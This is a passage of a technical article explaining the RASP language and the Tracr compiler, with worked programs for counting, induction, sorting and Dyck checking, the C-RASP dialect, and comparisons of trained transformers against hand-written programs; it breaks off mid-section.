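# Compiled transformer programs (RASP, Tracr) as tests of whether neural networks compose known primitives

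## What RASP is, and the claim about neural networks that it can test

RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, is a small programming language for describing what a transformer computes. Transformers are the type of neural network behind current language models, and each of RASP's few operations corresponds to one of their parts. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed RASP because transformers lacked a formal model of their computation. Recurrent networks, an older type that processes a sequence one item at a time, have a natural one in finite-state machines, which researchers had long used to reason about these networks and to extract small automata from trained ones. With RASP, a person can write a program, such as one that sorts a list, and read off a size of transformer that is large enough to run it. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues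 (2023), in *Tracr*, later supplied a compiler that computes the network's actual weights from the program.

Many people who study the insides of trained networks hope to describe what a network has learned to do on a task as a short program made of known, reusable operations. RASP makes this idea precise enough to test, because it fixes in advance the operations and how they may combine.

### The parts of a transformer

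A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in many small experiments, single characters. A learned table assigns a vector to each token, and in the simplest designs a second table assigns a vector to each position. The sum of the two is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. The stream therefore works as a memory that carries results from early layers to later ones. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole architecture in terms of the residual stream.

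Attention layers move information between positions, and nothing else in the network does. Each contains one or more heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, which gives three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys settle which positions the head draws on, and the values are what it carries over. The score of position *j* for position *i* is the dot product of the query at *i* with the key at *j*, divided by the square root of the length *d* of those vectors. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

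$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

The head's output at position *i* is the average of the values, weighted by $a_{ij}$, and one more matrix maps this average back into the residual stream. Position *i* "attends to" position *j* when $a_{ij}$ is large. GPT-type language models use causal attention, in which each position averages only over itself and earlier positions. Weiss and her co-authors modelled the other common type, in which every position can attend to every other.

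Feed-forward layers, or MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), work on each position separately. An MLP multiplies the vector at a position by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to every number in the result (a common choice sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies the output by a second matrix. After the last layer, another matrix turns the stream into one score for each possible output token. Most real models also rescale the stream between layers, which has no counterpart in RASP.

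All these matrices start out random. Training compares the model's outputs with the right answers on many examples, measures the error as a single number, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure, repeated many times, is called gradient descent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that people choose how a model learns but don't specify what it learns. Nobody writes the algorithm that the network ends up with.

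### Explanations built from primitives

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal computations to find out what the network has learned. One kind of explanation it can produce is a primitive-composition explanation, which describes a model's behaviour on a task as a short program made of known primitives. Primitives are basic operations, such as selecting matching positions or averaging values, that can be combined into larger computations. Barez and colleagues trace modern mechanistic interpretability to the "Circuits" research programme of 2020, which treated networks as compositions of interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms. They also point to work from the 1990s that turned recurrent networks into finite automata.

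An explanation of this form does more than summarise behaviour. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that an algorithmic explanation supports predictions about what would happen if someone changed the input or a component of the network. These predictions apply most widely when the network reuses the same parts, because changing a shared part should then have systematic effects across many inputs.

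A small set of reused primitives would also make a model much simpler to describe. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) describes the pessimistic case, in which a model handles each task in a way specific to that task. Researchers with a separate diagram for every task would then be no better off than if they just had the full model.

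Programs have another advantage over circuits, which are what the field usually produces. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's components that accounts for some behaviour. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) note in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* that circuits are usually specific to one input length and one template. If the relevant token can appear at any position, the circuit needs a connection from each one. A program needs only one instruction to find the matching position, and that instruction works at any length.

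### The operations of RASP

A RASP program starts with two sequences. `tokens` holds the input symbols and `indices` holds the position numbers, counted from 0. On the input "hello" they are h, e, l, l, o and 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Every further variable that holds one value for each position is a sequence operation. (Strictly, it is a function that returns such a sequence for any input, which is why one program serves all lengths.)

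Elementwise operations compute a new value at each position from the values already at that position. `indices + 1` gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and `tokens == "l"` gives false, false, true, true, false.

A program needs `select` and `aggregate` to combine values from different positions. `select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a yes-or-no comparison, and returns a square table called the selector, with a row for each query position and a column for each key position. With keys 0, 1, 2, queries 1, 2, 3 and the comparison "less than", the first row selects only the first column, the second row selects the first two, and the third selects all three. `aggregate` then averages a sequence of values over the selected columns of each row. With this selector and the values 10, 20, 30, it returns 10, 15, 20. If a row selects nothing, `aggregate` returns a default value for that row, normally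 0.

This pair corresponds to an attention head, and a short calculation shows how closely. Suppose a head gives every selected position the score *c* and every other position the score 0. If *m* of *n* positions are selected, softmax puts on each of them the weight

$$\frac{e^{c}}{m\,e^{c} + (n-m)}$$

which approaches 1/*m* as *c* grows. For two selected positions out of four and *c* = 10, the weight is already 0.49998. A head with large scores therefore computes RASP's plain average almost exactly.

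The last operation, `selector_width`, counts how many positions each row selects. Using the selector that matches equal tokens, it returns 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 on "hello", the number of times each letter occurs. A head can't count directly, because its attention weights always sum to 1 and so it can only average. Instead, a special beginning-of-sequence token is placed before the input, and every position also attends to it. The head averages a sequence that is 1 at the special token and 0 elsewhere. For the letter "l", it attends to three positions, so the average is 1/3. An elementwise step inverts this to 3 and subtracts 1, giving the count of 2. Without the special token, the same result requires a second head.

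| RASP | What it gives | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| `tokens`, `indices` | input symbols and position numbers | token and position embeddings |
| sequence operation | one value per position | content of the residual stream |
| elementwise operation | a new value from values at the same position | MLP |
| `select` | which positions each position draws on | attention pattern |
| `aggregate` | the average over those positions | weighted average of values in a head |
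| `selector_width` | the number of those positions | attention followed by an MLP |

The dependencies between operations then determine the size of the network. Each `aggregate` becomes a head in a layer after everything it uses, and each elementwise operation goes into the earliest MLP where its inputs are available. Weiss and colleagues planned the layers and heads but left computing the concrete weights to others.

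### Two programs worked by hand

Lindner and colleagues use as their running example a program that computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Take the input x a c x. The first line is elementwise and gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages `is_x` over them:

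| Position | Token | Values averaged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

In a transformer this takes one MLP for the first line and one attention head after it for the other two.

The second program uses attention twice. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, set a small task in which letters and numbers alternate and the sequence ends in a letter. The right output is the number that followed the same letter earlier on. For a1b2a the answer is 1. In RASP, with causal attention:

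```
back_one = select(indices, indices - 1, ==)
prev     = aggregate(back_one, tokens)
match    = select(prev, tokens, ==)
answer   = aggregate(match, tokens)
```

The first two lines note at each position which token came just before it:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | a | 1 | b | 2 | a |
| `prev` | none | a | 1 | b | 2 |

The last two lines compare the current token with these notes. At position 4 the token is "a", and the only position whose note reads "a" is position 1. The program copies the token from there, which is 1. At every other position the matching note, if there is one, lies further on in the sequence, where causal attention cannot reach, so the program returns its default. (In the original RASP without causal attention, `match` would need the added condition that the key comes earlier than the query.)

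Heads that perform the second step are called induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines them as heads that attend to earlier positions whose preceding token matches the current token, and copy the token they find there. They depend on a head in an earlier layer to record, at each position, the token before it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one attention layer would not be enough, because the "1" and the final "a" share no information at the start. The first step has to bring the earlier "a" to the position of the "1" before the final "a" can match it.

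This program is a full composition because it uses one pair of primitives twice, and the output of the first use becomes the key of the second. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) include its one-step shift and induction step in a small library of functions, which they use to write a one-line program for copying a string and a much longer one for decimal addition.

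### What RASP leaves out, and what it lets in

A RASP program runs straight through from start to finish. It cannot loop as many times as the input requires, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and cannot repeat them. An elementwise conditional can pick one of two values at each position, but every part of the program still runs. Any procedure that walks along the input and updates a running state is therefore hard to write, and often impossible. Models that generate text can partly get around this limit, because they run once for every token they produce and each run takes in the output of the previous ones, so generation acts as an outer loop.

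The other main restriction on attention is that whether position *i* selects position *j* can depend only on the values held at *i* and *j*. A single selector therefore cannot express a relation among three positions, such as one number in a list being the sum of two others. A program that marks every such number would need earlier steps to gather information about pairs into one place.

In other respects, RASP is arguably too permissive. It allows any elementwise function, because a large enough MLP can approximate practically any function. Zhou and colleagues object that RASP therefore includes programs that a transformer could represent in theory but could not easily learn. Their second example is arithmetic on positions. Halving a position number takes one short line of RASP, but a transformer that does this may need entirely different position vectors for inputs of different lengths.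 They proposed a narrower language, RASP-L, and theorists have since worked with another restricted dialect, C-RASP, which is built around counting.

RASP is also tidier than the real thing. Its selectors are all-or-nothing, while a trained head may spread its weight unevenly over many positions, and that flexibility can be useful. For one bracket-matching task Weiss and colleagues had to add an operator that selects the best match before they could write the most economical solution. Nor do they expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, since no person could write one in any programming language. Its natural subjects are tasks for which people already know an algorithm. Six kinds recur in the literature:

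- **Histogram:** give for each token the number of times it occurs in the input, so that abbc becomes 1, 2, 2, 1.
- **Sort:** return the tokens in order, so that cbab becomes abbc.
- **Reverse:** return the tokens from last to first, so that abbc becomes cbba.
- **Copy:** repeat the input, either with all tokens different (where the induction program is enough) or with repeated tokens (where it is not).
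- **Parity:** decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or an even number of 1s.
- **Dyck languages:** decide whether brackets are correctly balanced and nested. Dyck-1 has one type of bracket and Dyck-2 has two, so ([]) belongs to Dyck-2 and ([)] does not.

### Three claims to keep apart

Saying that transformers "implement" a RASP program can mean that a transformer can express the program, that a transformer can learn it through training, or that a given trained model runs it. Evidence that establishes one of these may be almost irrelevant to the others.

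A transformer can express a task if some set of weights would make it perform that task. A single construction shows this, and RASP was designed to make such constructions easy, so writing a program for the task is normally enough. Showing that no such weights exist requires a proof, because failing to find a program shows only that any such program is not obvious.

Claims about learnability are claims about gradient descent. The evidence for them comes from training networks, preferably many times from different random starts, and from theorems about which solutions training tends to find. High accuracy on inputs like those in training is weak support, because a large network can reach it in other ways. Experimenters therefore often test on inputs longer than any in the training data. These tests still measure only behaviour. Zhou and colleagues use short programs to predict which tasks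 transformers will learn well, but they say explicitly that they do not claim the learned weights resemble those a compiler would produce.

A particular model runs the program only if the program's intermediate values are present in the network and the output depends on them. According to Huang and colleagues, theoretical work had shown that transformers can carry out RASP-like computations but had left open whether trained ones do so in a form that people can read.

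The induction task shows why outputs alone cannot establish which program a network is running. If a letter has occurred twice before, a program needs a rule for which occurrence to copy from. The network that Friedman and colleagues designed uses the closest match, while the library function of Zhou and colleagues uses the first. The two give identical answers on any input where the final letter has occurred only once before. In the copy task, a network could use an even cruder method. If every training string had exactly five tokens, it could fetch the token five positions back without matching anything, which would work on five-token strings but fail on six-token ones.

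Longer or unusual inputs will distinguish some of these candidates. A causal intervention, which changes or removes part of the model's computation to see whether the output changes, can distinguish them more directly. If a researcher erases the record of previous tokens, a model that runs the induction program should fail because its second step has nothing to match, while a model that counts five positions back should give the same output as before.

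If a trained model runs a program, then a transformer can express that program and training has found it at least once. But a program can meet both of those conditions without a particular trained model running it, and most of the difficulty is in looking inside the model to check. One obstacle is superposition, in which a network stores more variables than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Such a network may hold the value of `prev` at every position without any dimension, or any cleanly separate group of dimensions, that a researcher could identify as its location.

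## Building a transformer from a program: the Tracr compiler

Tracr takes a RASP program, a list of allowed tokens and a maximum input length, and calculates all the weights of a transformer directly from them, without training data or gradient descent. In the resulting network, every variable has its own labelled dimensions and every weight has a known purpose. In a trained network, a variable such as `prev` may have no identifiable location.

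### From program to weights in six steps

Lindner and colleagues divide compilation into six steps. The example here is the fraction-of-x program, with "x" and "y" as the only tokens and a maximum length of three.

1. Tracr traces the program into a graph. `tokens` and `indices` are the starting points, the output variable is the end, and every operation in between is a node.
2. It works out which values each variable can take. `is_x` can be 0 or 1, and `frac_prevs` can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. These lists are always finite, because the vocabulary and the length are. They sometimes include values that never occur.
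3. It translates each node separately into an MLP block or an attention block.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers in order of dependence and merges layers whose contents can run in parallel. The result is always correct but sometimes deeper than necessary, because Tracr uses rules of thumb instead of searching for the smallest network.
5. It lays out the residual stream. Each variable gets a subspace orthogonal to all the others and keeps it through the whole network, including the layers that never use it.
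6. It assembles the weight matrices and adjusts their shapes to fit an ordinary transformer implementation.

Steps 3 to 5 use an intermediate language called Craft, which sits between RASP and the weights like assembly language between a programming language and machine code. Craft performs linear algebra on vector spaces with named dimensions, so a block can read `is_x` and write `frac_prevs` by name. Row and column numbers appear only in step 6, so a developer has to rewrite only that step to support a different transformer implementation.

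Tracr stores a variable in one of two ways. The default, categorical encoding has one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension of the current value and 0 in the rest (a "one-hot" vector). The numerical encoding stores the value itself in a single dimension. Averages normally require the numerical encoding, because averaging the one-hot vectors for 1 and 3 gives a vector with 0.5 in each of those two dimensions, not the vector for 2.

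The encoding also determines the structure of an MLP block. For categorical inputs, the block is a lookup table, and for a function of two variables its first layer has one unit for each pair of values. For numerical inputs, the first layer divides the number line into intervals around the values found in step 2, and the second layer assigns an output to each interval. The block approximates the function only near inputs that can occur, which is all the program needs.

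### How a selector becomes a matrix

The four matrices of an attention head do their work in two pairs. If $x$ is the residual stream with one row per position, and $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, then

$$W_{QK} = \frac{W_Q W_K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_V W_O, \qquad \text{output} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(x\,W_{QK}\,x^{\top}\right) x\,W_{OV}$$

$W_{QK}$ alone determines which positions the head attends to, and $W_{OV}$ determines which dimensions it copies and where it writes them. Tracr therefore encodes `select` in $W_{QK}$ and `aggregate` in $W_{OV}$, then splits them into $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ at the end.

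One-hot vectors make the translation of `select` very simple. If the query is the one-hot vector for value *a* and the key is the one-hot vector for value *b*, their score is the matrix entry in row *a* and column *b*. The compiler only has to copy the truth table of the comparison into the matrix. For the selector `prevs`, which picks each position and all earlier ones, the table for five positions is

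$$\tilde W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0&0\\ 1&1&0&0&0\\ 1&1&1&0&0\\ 1&1&1&1&0\\ 1&1&1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

with a row for each query position and a column for each key position. Tracr then adds a term for the beginning-of-sequence token and multiplies everything by 100:

$$W_{QK} = 100\left(\tilde W_{QK} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u_{\text{one}}\,u_{\text{bos}}^{\top}\right)$$

Here $u_{\text{one}}$ is the unit vector of a dimension that always holds 1, and $u_{\text{bos}}$ is the unit vector of the dimension that marks the start token. Selected positions now score 100, the start token scores 50 and all other positions score 0. If a row selects four positions, softmax gives each of them about a quarter of the weight, the start token about 5 × 10⁻²³, and each unselected position about 10⁻⁴⁴. If a row selects nothing, the start token has the highest score and gets practically all the weight. When the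 program needs a count, Tracr replaces the ½ with 1, so that the start token always scores the same as the selected positions.

### The fraction-of-x program as a network

Lindner and colleagues compiled the same program for a slightly larger vocabulary and five positions. The residual stream of this network has 14 dimensions, and 12 of them hold the input embeddings:

| Dimensions | Number | Content |
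|---|---|---|
| `tokens` (a, b, c, x, start, padding) | 6 | one-hot code of the token |
| `indices` (0 to 4) | 5 | one-hot code of the position |
| `one` | 1 | always 1 |
| `is_x` | 1 | 1 if the token is "x", otherwise 0 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | the output |

The network has an attention layer, an MLP, a second attention layer and a second MLP. The program needs only the middle two, an MLP followed by attention. Because the architecture has to begin with attention and end with an MLP, Tracr fills the first and last positions with layers that add zero to the residual stream.

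On the input x a c x, the embedding at the position of the "c" sets the dimensions for token c, index 2 and `one` to 1 and the other eleven to 0. The first attention layer changes nothing. The first MLP writes a 1 into `is_x` at the two positions with an "x" and leaves it at 0 at the "c". In the second attention layer, the query at the "c" is the code for index 2, which gives positions 0, 1 and 2 a score of 100. The head averages their `is_x` values, 1, 0 and 0, and writes 1/3 into `frac_prevs`. The last MLP changes nothing, and the output layer reads the answer from `frac_prevs`.

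Nearly all of this head's weights are zero. By the formula above, $W_{QK}$ has 196 entries, of which fifteen equal 100, one equals 50 and the rest are zero. $W_{OV}$ needs only one non-zero entry, which maps `is_x` to `frac_prevs`. The task does not require all 14 dimensions, and Lindner and colleagues used training to compress the network into fewer.

### Sorting 3 5 4 2

The sorting program computes where each token belongs and then moves it there:

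```
lower  = select(tokens, tokens, <)
rank   = selector_width(lower)
source = select(rank, indices, ==)
result = aggregate(source, tokens)
```

The first two lines count, for each token, how many input tokens are strictly smaller. This count is the token's rank, starting from 0.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| smaller tokens | 2 | 3, 4, 2 | 3, 2 | none |
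| `rank` | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| `result` | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The last two lines move each token to the position that matches its rank. Attention can only fetch values, so each position selects the token whose rank equals its own index. Position 0 finds rank 0 at position 3 and copies the 2 from there. Position 1 finds rank 1 at position 0 and copies the 3. Since every position selects exactly one token, the head can copy that token's one-hot code without averaging it with others.

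This network also has two attention layers and two MLPs. The first attention layer and MLP compute the rank, the second attention layer moves the tokens, and the second MLP does nothing. Lindner and colleagues list 25 dimension labels for this model, including six for the possible values of the rank and five for the sorted output. The model uses bidirectional attention. The program would fail with causal attention because the first position could not fetch a small number from later in the sequence.

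The counting step shows how much of a compiled network is lookup. The head returns 1/(1 + *w*), where *w* is the count, and the MLP must recover *w*. With at most five tokens, the head can return only 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 or 1/6, so the MLP only has to tell these six numbers apart and doesn't need to compute reciprocals. The task gets harder with length because neighbouring values move closer together. The gap is 0.033 between 1/5 and 1/6, but only 0.0001 between 1/100 and 1/101.

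The listing in Lindner and colleagues' paper has "<=" in its first line, although their text describes counting the smaller tokens. With "<=", each token would also count itself. The ranks for 3 5 4 2 would then be 2, 4, 3 and 1, so no token would match position 0 and no position would match the 5. The program library that DeepMind published with the compiler uses "<", so the error is only in the printed listing.

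Repeated tokens break even the correct program, because two equal tokens get the same rank and the next rank stays empty. DeepMind's library includes a second version that first adds a small multiple of the position to each number. With a maximum length of five, the input 2 4 1 2 becomes 2, 4.2, 1.4, 2.6, whose ranks are 1, 3, 0 and 2, so the output is 1 2 2 4.

Lindner and colleagues call another program in the same collection a Dyck checker, but it keeps a separate running balance for each type of bracket and never checks how the types nest. It therefore accepts ([)], which is not in Dyck-2. DeepMind's library uses the name "shuffle Dyck", the established term for this looser language. People who use a compiled model as a known answer, for example to test interpretability tools, need to read the program's code to confirm what it computes.

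### What the restrictions reveal

Tracr compiles only a subset of RASP, but Lindner and colleagues were able to rewrite the programs for all of Weiss and colleagues' tasks to fit that subset. Each restriction reflects a slight mismatch between RASP's operations and the transformer's parts.

RASP programs can join selectors with `and`, `or` and `not`, but Tracr generally does not allow this. The original RASP sorting program used these operators to handle repeated tokens, selecting every token that is smaller, or equal and further left. `not` is easy because it only reverses a truth table. For `and`, the compiler could add the two tables. Positions that satisfy both conditions then score 2 and all others at most 1, and after multiplication by 100, softmax keeps only the double matches. The same sum fails for `or`. A position that satisfies both conditions scores 200 and a position that satisfies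 one scores 100, so softmax gives the first about 10⁴³ times the weight of the second, but RASP requires equal weights. Lindner and colleagues prove that if the two selectors use unrelated variables, no other matrix solves the problem, apart from some very special selectors.

A programmer can get around this by having an earlier MLP combine the variables into pairs, which takes one dimension for every pair of values. Ten tokens and twenty positions would take 200 dimensions. A single selector in RASP can therefore require an extra layer and a much wider residual stream in a real transformer.

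Tracr requires a start token because a selector row may be empty, but softmax always makes a head put its attention weight somewhere. According to DeepMind's documentation, an empty row without the start token would behave like a full one, because equal scores give equal weights. Some trained models also direct attention to the first token when a head has nothing to fetch, so using the start token this way is less artificial than it may seem.

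Tracr's attention blocks accept only categorical keys and queries. If both were single numbers *k* and *q*, the score would be a multiple of their product. For *q* = 2 and keys 1, 2 and 3, the products are 2, 4 and 6, so the head would favour the largest key, 3, over the matching key, 2. One-hot codes avoid this but need a dimension for every position, so Tracr turns a single RASP program into a different network for each maximum length.

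Attention heads can also match numbers without one-hot codes. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) uses the score $2qk - k^2$, which is largest where *k* equals *q*. For *q* = 2, the scores at *k* = 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 4 and 3. This needs only *k* and its square in the residual stream, but neighbouring positions get similar scores, so the head must multiply the scores by a large factor to separate them.

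The compiled networks also have no layer normalization, which most real models use to rescale the stream between layers. Normalization divides the vector at each position by a measure of its size, so a stored 1/3 would become a different number at each position, depending on what else the stream contained there. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) lists two further assumptions of RASP and Tracr that current language models violate. MLPs in these models often have no constant terms, and most models encode position by rotating queries and keys instead of adding a position vector to the stream.

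Sah found ways around all three and compiled arithmetic circuits into two pretrained language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, without any training. In such models, the factor by which normalization scales its input can vary more than 250-fold between tokens, and Sah proves that a single MLP layer without constant terms cannot compute a yes-or-no threshold at every scale. The circuits therefore store a reference value next to each number. Normalization multiplies both by the same factor, so their ratio, which further layers compute, stays the same. The circuits occupy extra dimensions added to the stream (1,140 in Granite and 2,555 in Qwen), and their non-zero weights make up less than 0.06% of the model. With the circuits added, Granite answered 99.17% of six-digit arithmetic problems correctly and Qwen answered 100%. Programs can therefore be compiled into models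 that use normalization, even though Tracr does not support it.

### Three idealizations, and a language that compiles exactly

Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, trace the mismatch to three assumptions in RASP itself:

- Attention is "average-hard": it divides its weight equally among the best-scoring positions and gives exactly zero to all others. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero.
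- A selector can use any comparison between two values, while a real head can compute only dot products of queries and keys.
- A feed-forward layer can compute any computable function. The theorem usually cited in support covers only continuous functions, and only approximately.

Tracr fixes the second by restricting selectors and limiting the input length, and it approximates the other two. The approximation is excellent at a fixed maximum length, as seen in the weights of 10⁻⁴⁴, but without a maximum it fails once inputs are long enough. If one selected position scores 10 and all others score 0, the selected position's weight falls to half when about 22,000 others compete with it. A larger score only increases the number of positions needed for this to happen.

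Yang, Chiang and colleagues explain the general problem with a result Hahn proved in 2020. Suppose a transformer uses softmax attention, the same parameters at every length, bounded position vectors, and feed-forward steps that magnify small differences by at most a fixed factor. Then changing one of its *n* input tokens changes any later value by at most a constant times 1/*n*. Changing a single token can flip the parity of the input, so the outputs for "odd" and "even" must get closer together as inputs get longer.

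This is awkward for anyone who wants to build programs out of parts. If one module's outputs differ by only 1/*n*, and the next module expects a fixed difference between true and false, the two do not fit together. Small errors are harmless as long as the difference stays fixed, because an MLP can round them away. The function

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x - \tfrac14\right) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x - \tfrac34\right), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

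turns everything up to 1/4 into 0 and everything from 3/4 upwards into 1. To keep the difference fixed at every length, Yang, Chiang and colleagues either multiply the attention scores by a factor that grows with *n* or let the position vectors grow. Under these conditions softmax attention can imitate broad classes of hard attention.

Yang and Chiang instead change the language to a dialect called C-RASP. It is equivalent to a temporal counting logic, a formal language for statements about how often something has been true so far. C-RASP has no selectors, and its only operation that connects positions counts those, up to and including the current one, where a condition holds. Programs can add, subtract and compare counts and combine the resulting conditions with `and` and `not`.

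A checker for Dyck-1 takes only a few lines in C-RASP. It counts opening and closing brackets, marks a violation wherever more have closed than opened, and counts the violations. A string passes if the last position has no violations behind it and equal numbers of both brackets. The string)( has equal numbers but fails:

| Token | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opened so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
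| closed so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| violation here | no | no | yes | no |
| violations so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The compiled transformer counts with a head that attends equally to the start token and every token up to the current one. The head's query and key matrices are zero, so all scores are 0 and softmax gives exactly equal weights. At the *i*-th token, counting from 1, the head averages over *i* + 1 positions and returns the count divided by *i* + 1. This division doesn't change the result of comparing two counts at the same token, because both have the same denominator. At the third token above, the model compares 1/4 with 2/4 instead of 1 with 2.

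The differences still shrink with length, but layer normalization can correct this. An MLP first cuts every value at position *i* down to plus or minus 0.5/(*i* + 1), so that all values there have the same magnitude. Normalization then rescales them to exactly 1 or −1. (The transformer stores each value together with its negative, so the mean is always zero and normalization only rescales.) Layer normalization, which Tracr had to remove, thus restores a fixed difference between true and false at any length. Yang and Chiang prove that every C-RASP program compiles into a softmax transformer in this way, with no position vectors, no maximum length and no more blocks than the nesting depth of the counts, which is two for the Dyck-1 checker. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, which real hardware does not provide.

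C-RASP gives up some expressive power in exchange for exactness. It does not seem able to express Dyck-2, or even to detect two adjacent "a"s. It can look up an item that depends on the current token, but *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) proves that the number of counts such a program needs grows exponentially with the size of the task. Each count needs its own dimensions, so the width of the compiled transformer grows exponentially too. An ordinary attention head avoids this problem because it can weight positions unequally.

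C-RASP also cannot express everything that softmax transformers can do with counts. According to *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025), it captures only linear relations between counts, together with remainders. It cannot express a condition such as "the square of the number of a's is at least the number of b's", yet trained softmax transformers classified strings by conditions of this kind with about 99% accuracy. C-RASP is therefore a lower bound on what transformers can express. It has become important because of its connection with the tasks on which trained transformers keep working on longer inputs, which Huang and colleagues also point out.

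### What a construction proves

Researchers now have many ways to write weights by hand. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects recipes for tasks from basic arithmetic in feed-forward layers to routing data with attention. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), frontier language models received a game's description and source code and wrote the weights of a network that plays it. One of these networks has 20,486 weights, of which only 815 are nonzero. The nonzero weights leading into its second layer are all in the hundreds, so its units behave like switches. The models' ordinary programs for the same game still scored higher than their networks.

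Every such construction proves that suitable weights exist and gives an upper bound on the network size needed, since a smaller network might also be enough. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) builds standard learning algorithms into transformers by hand, and its proofs show how many layers and units are enough to implement an algorithm, "though not necessarily learn" it. Tracr involves no training, so its success doesn't show what training would produce.

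Training would be unlikely to produce weights like the compiled ones. Nearly all compiled weights are exactly zero, and the variables line up with single dimensions. Rotating the residual stream of a Tracr model and adjusting every matrix to match leaves the outputs unchanged, but the variables no longer line up with single dimensions. Infinitely many such rotations exist, so gradient descent could find the same program and still produce weights that look nothing like Tracr's.

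The existence of an equivalent program also does not show that a network is a composition of familiar parts. Yang and Chiang prove a converse to their theorem, that for every transformer with causal softmax attention, fixed-precision numbers and no position vectors, a formula in their counting logic computes the same thing. This holds whether the network's weights are random or trained. The proof works through the network's numbers bit by bit and doesn't guarantee a short or readable formula. Someone who explains a network as a composition of primitives makes the stronger claim that a short program is enough.

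In one of Sah's experiments, construction and training gave different results. Besides compiling arithmetic into the two language models, Sah fine-tuned them on 12,800 arithmetic examples by a standard method that trains small additional matrices. The fine-tuned models reached 42.2% and 61.7%, against 99.17% and 100% for the compiled circuits. The comparison is not entirely even, because the circuits had extra dimensions and the fine-tuning lasted only 400 steps. A longer run might have done better, but Sah could not have determined that from the compiled circuits.

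## Trained transformers compared with hand-written programs

One way to learn whether training produces the programs people write is to train a network on a task with a known program and compare it with a compiled network of the same size. If they differ, it matters whether the trained network runs the same algorithm but stores its variables in another form, runs a different algorithm built from the same operations, or uses an operation that nobody had listed as a primitive.

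### Eight tasks at the size the program needs

Weiss and colleagues wrote RASP programs for eight tasks and worked out how many layers and heads each program needs. They then trained four transformers of that size on each task, varying only the learning rate and how fast it decayed. They trained each network on 50,000 sequences of up to 100 tokens.

The "double histogram" task is to count, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur as often as it does, including itself, so abbc becomes 2, 1, 1, 2. The "most frequent" task is to list the distinct tokens from most to least frequent, so abbccddd becomes dbca. The Dyck tasks are to determine at every position whether the brackets so far are balanced, could still become balanced, or can no longer be balanced.

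| Task | Layers | Heads per layer | Best accuracy | Attention matches the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 2 | 1 | 99.99% | partly |
| Histogram, start token | 1 | 1 | 100% | yes |
| Histogram, no start token | 1 | 2 | 99.97% | no |
| Double histogram | 2 | 2 | 99.58% | no |
| Sort | 2 | 1 | 99.96% | no |
| Most frequent | 3 | 2 | 95.99% | no |
| Dyck-1 | 2 | 1 | 99.67% | no |
| Dyck-2 | 3 | 1 | 99.85% | no |

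The accuracies show that the sizes are sufficient, though less clearly for "most frequent". To see how the networks solve the tasks, which accuracy doesn't show, Weiss and her co-authors compared pictures of the trained attention weights with the program's selectors. The two matched fully only for the histogram with a start token.

On the task of reversing a sequence, the trained transformer matched the hand-written program in one of two layers. The program's first layer computes the length of the input by averaging over the whole sequence, and its second layer uses the length to fetch the token from the opposite position. The trained transformer's second-layer head fetched tokens in the same way, but its first-layer head gave more weight to the last position instead of weighting all positions evenly. This could also supply the length, since the last index is one less than the length, but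 nobody tested whether the network used it that way.

Attention weights show which positions a head draws on, but not what information it carries over or what the MLP does with the result. A match or mismatch between the attention patterns of a trained transformer and a hand-written program is therefore only suggestive.

### Smaller networks, and a different way to sort

Weiss and colleagues also trained smaller networks to see how tightly the programs bound the network size a task requires. When they doubled the number of heads to make up for a missing layer, they also doubled the embedding dimension. The table gives average accuracies in per cent.

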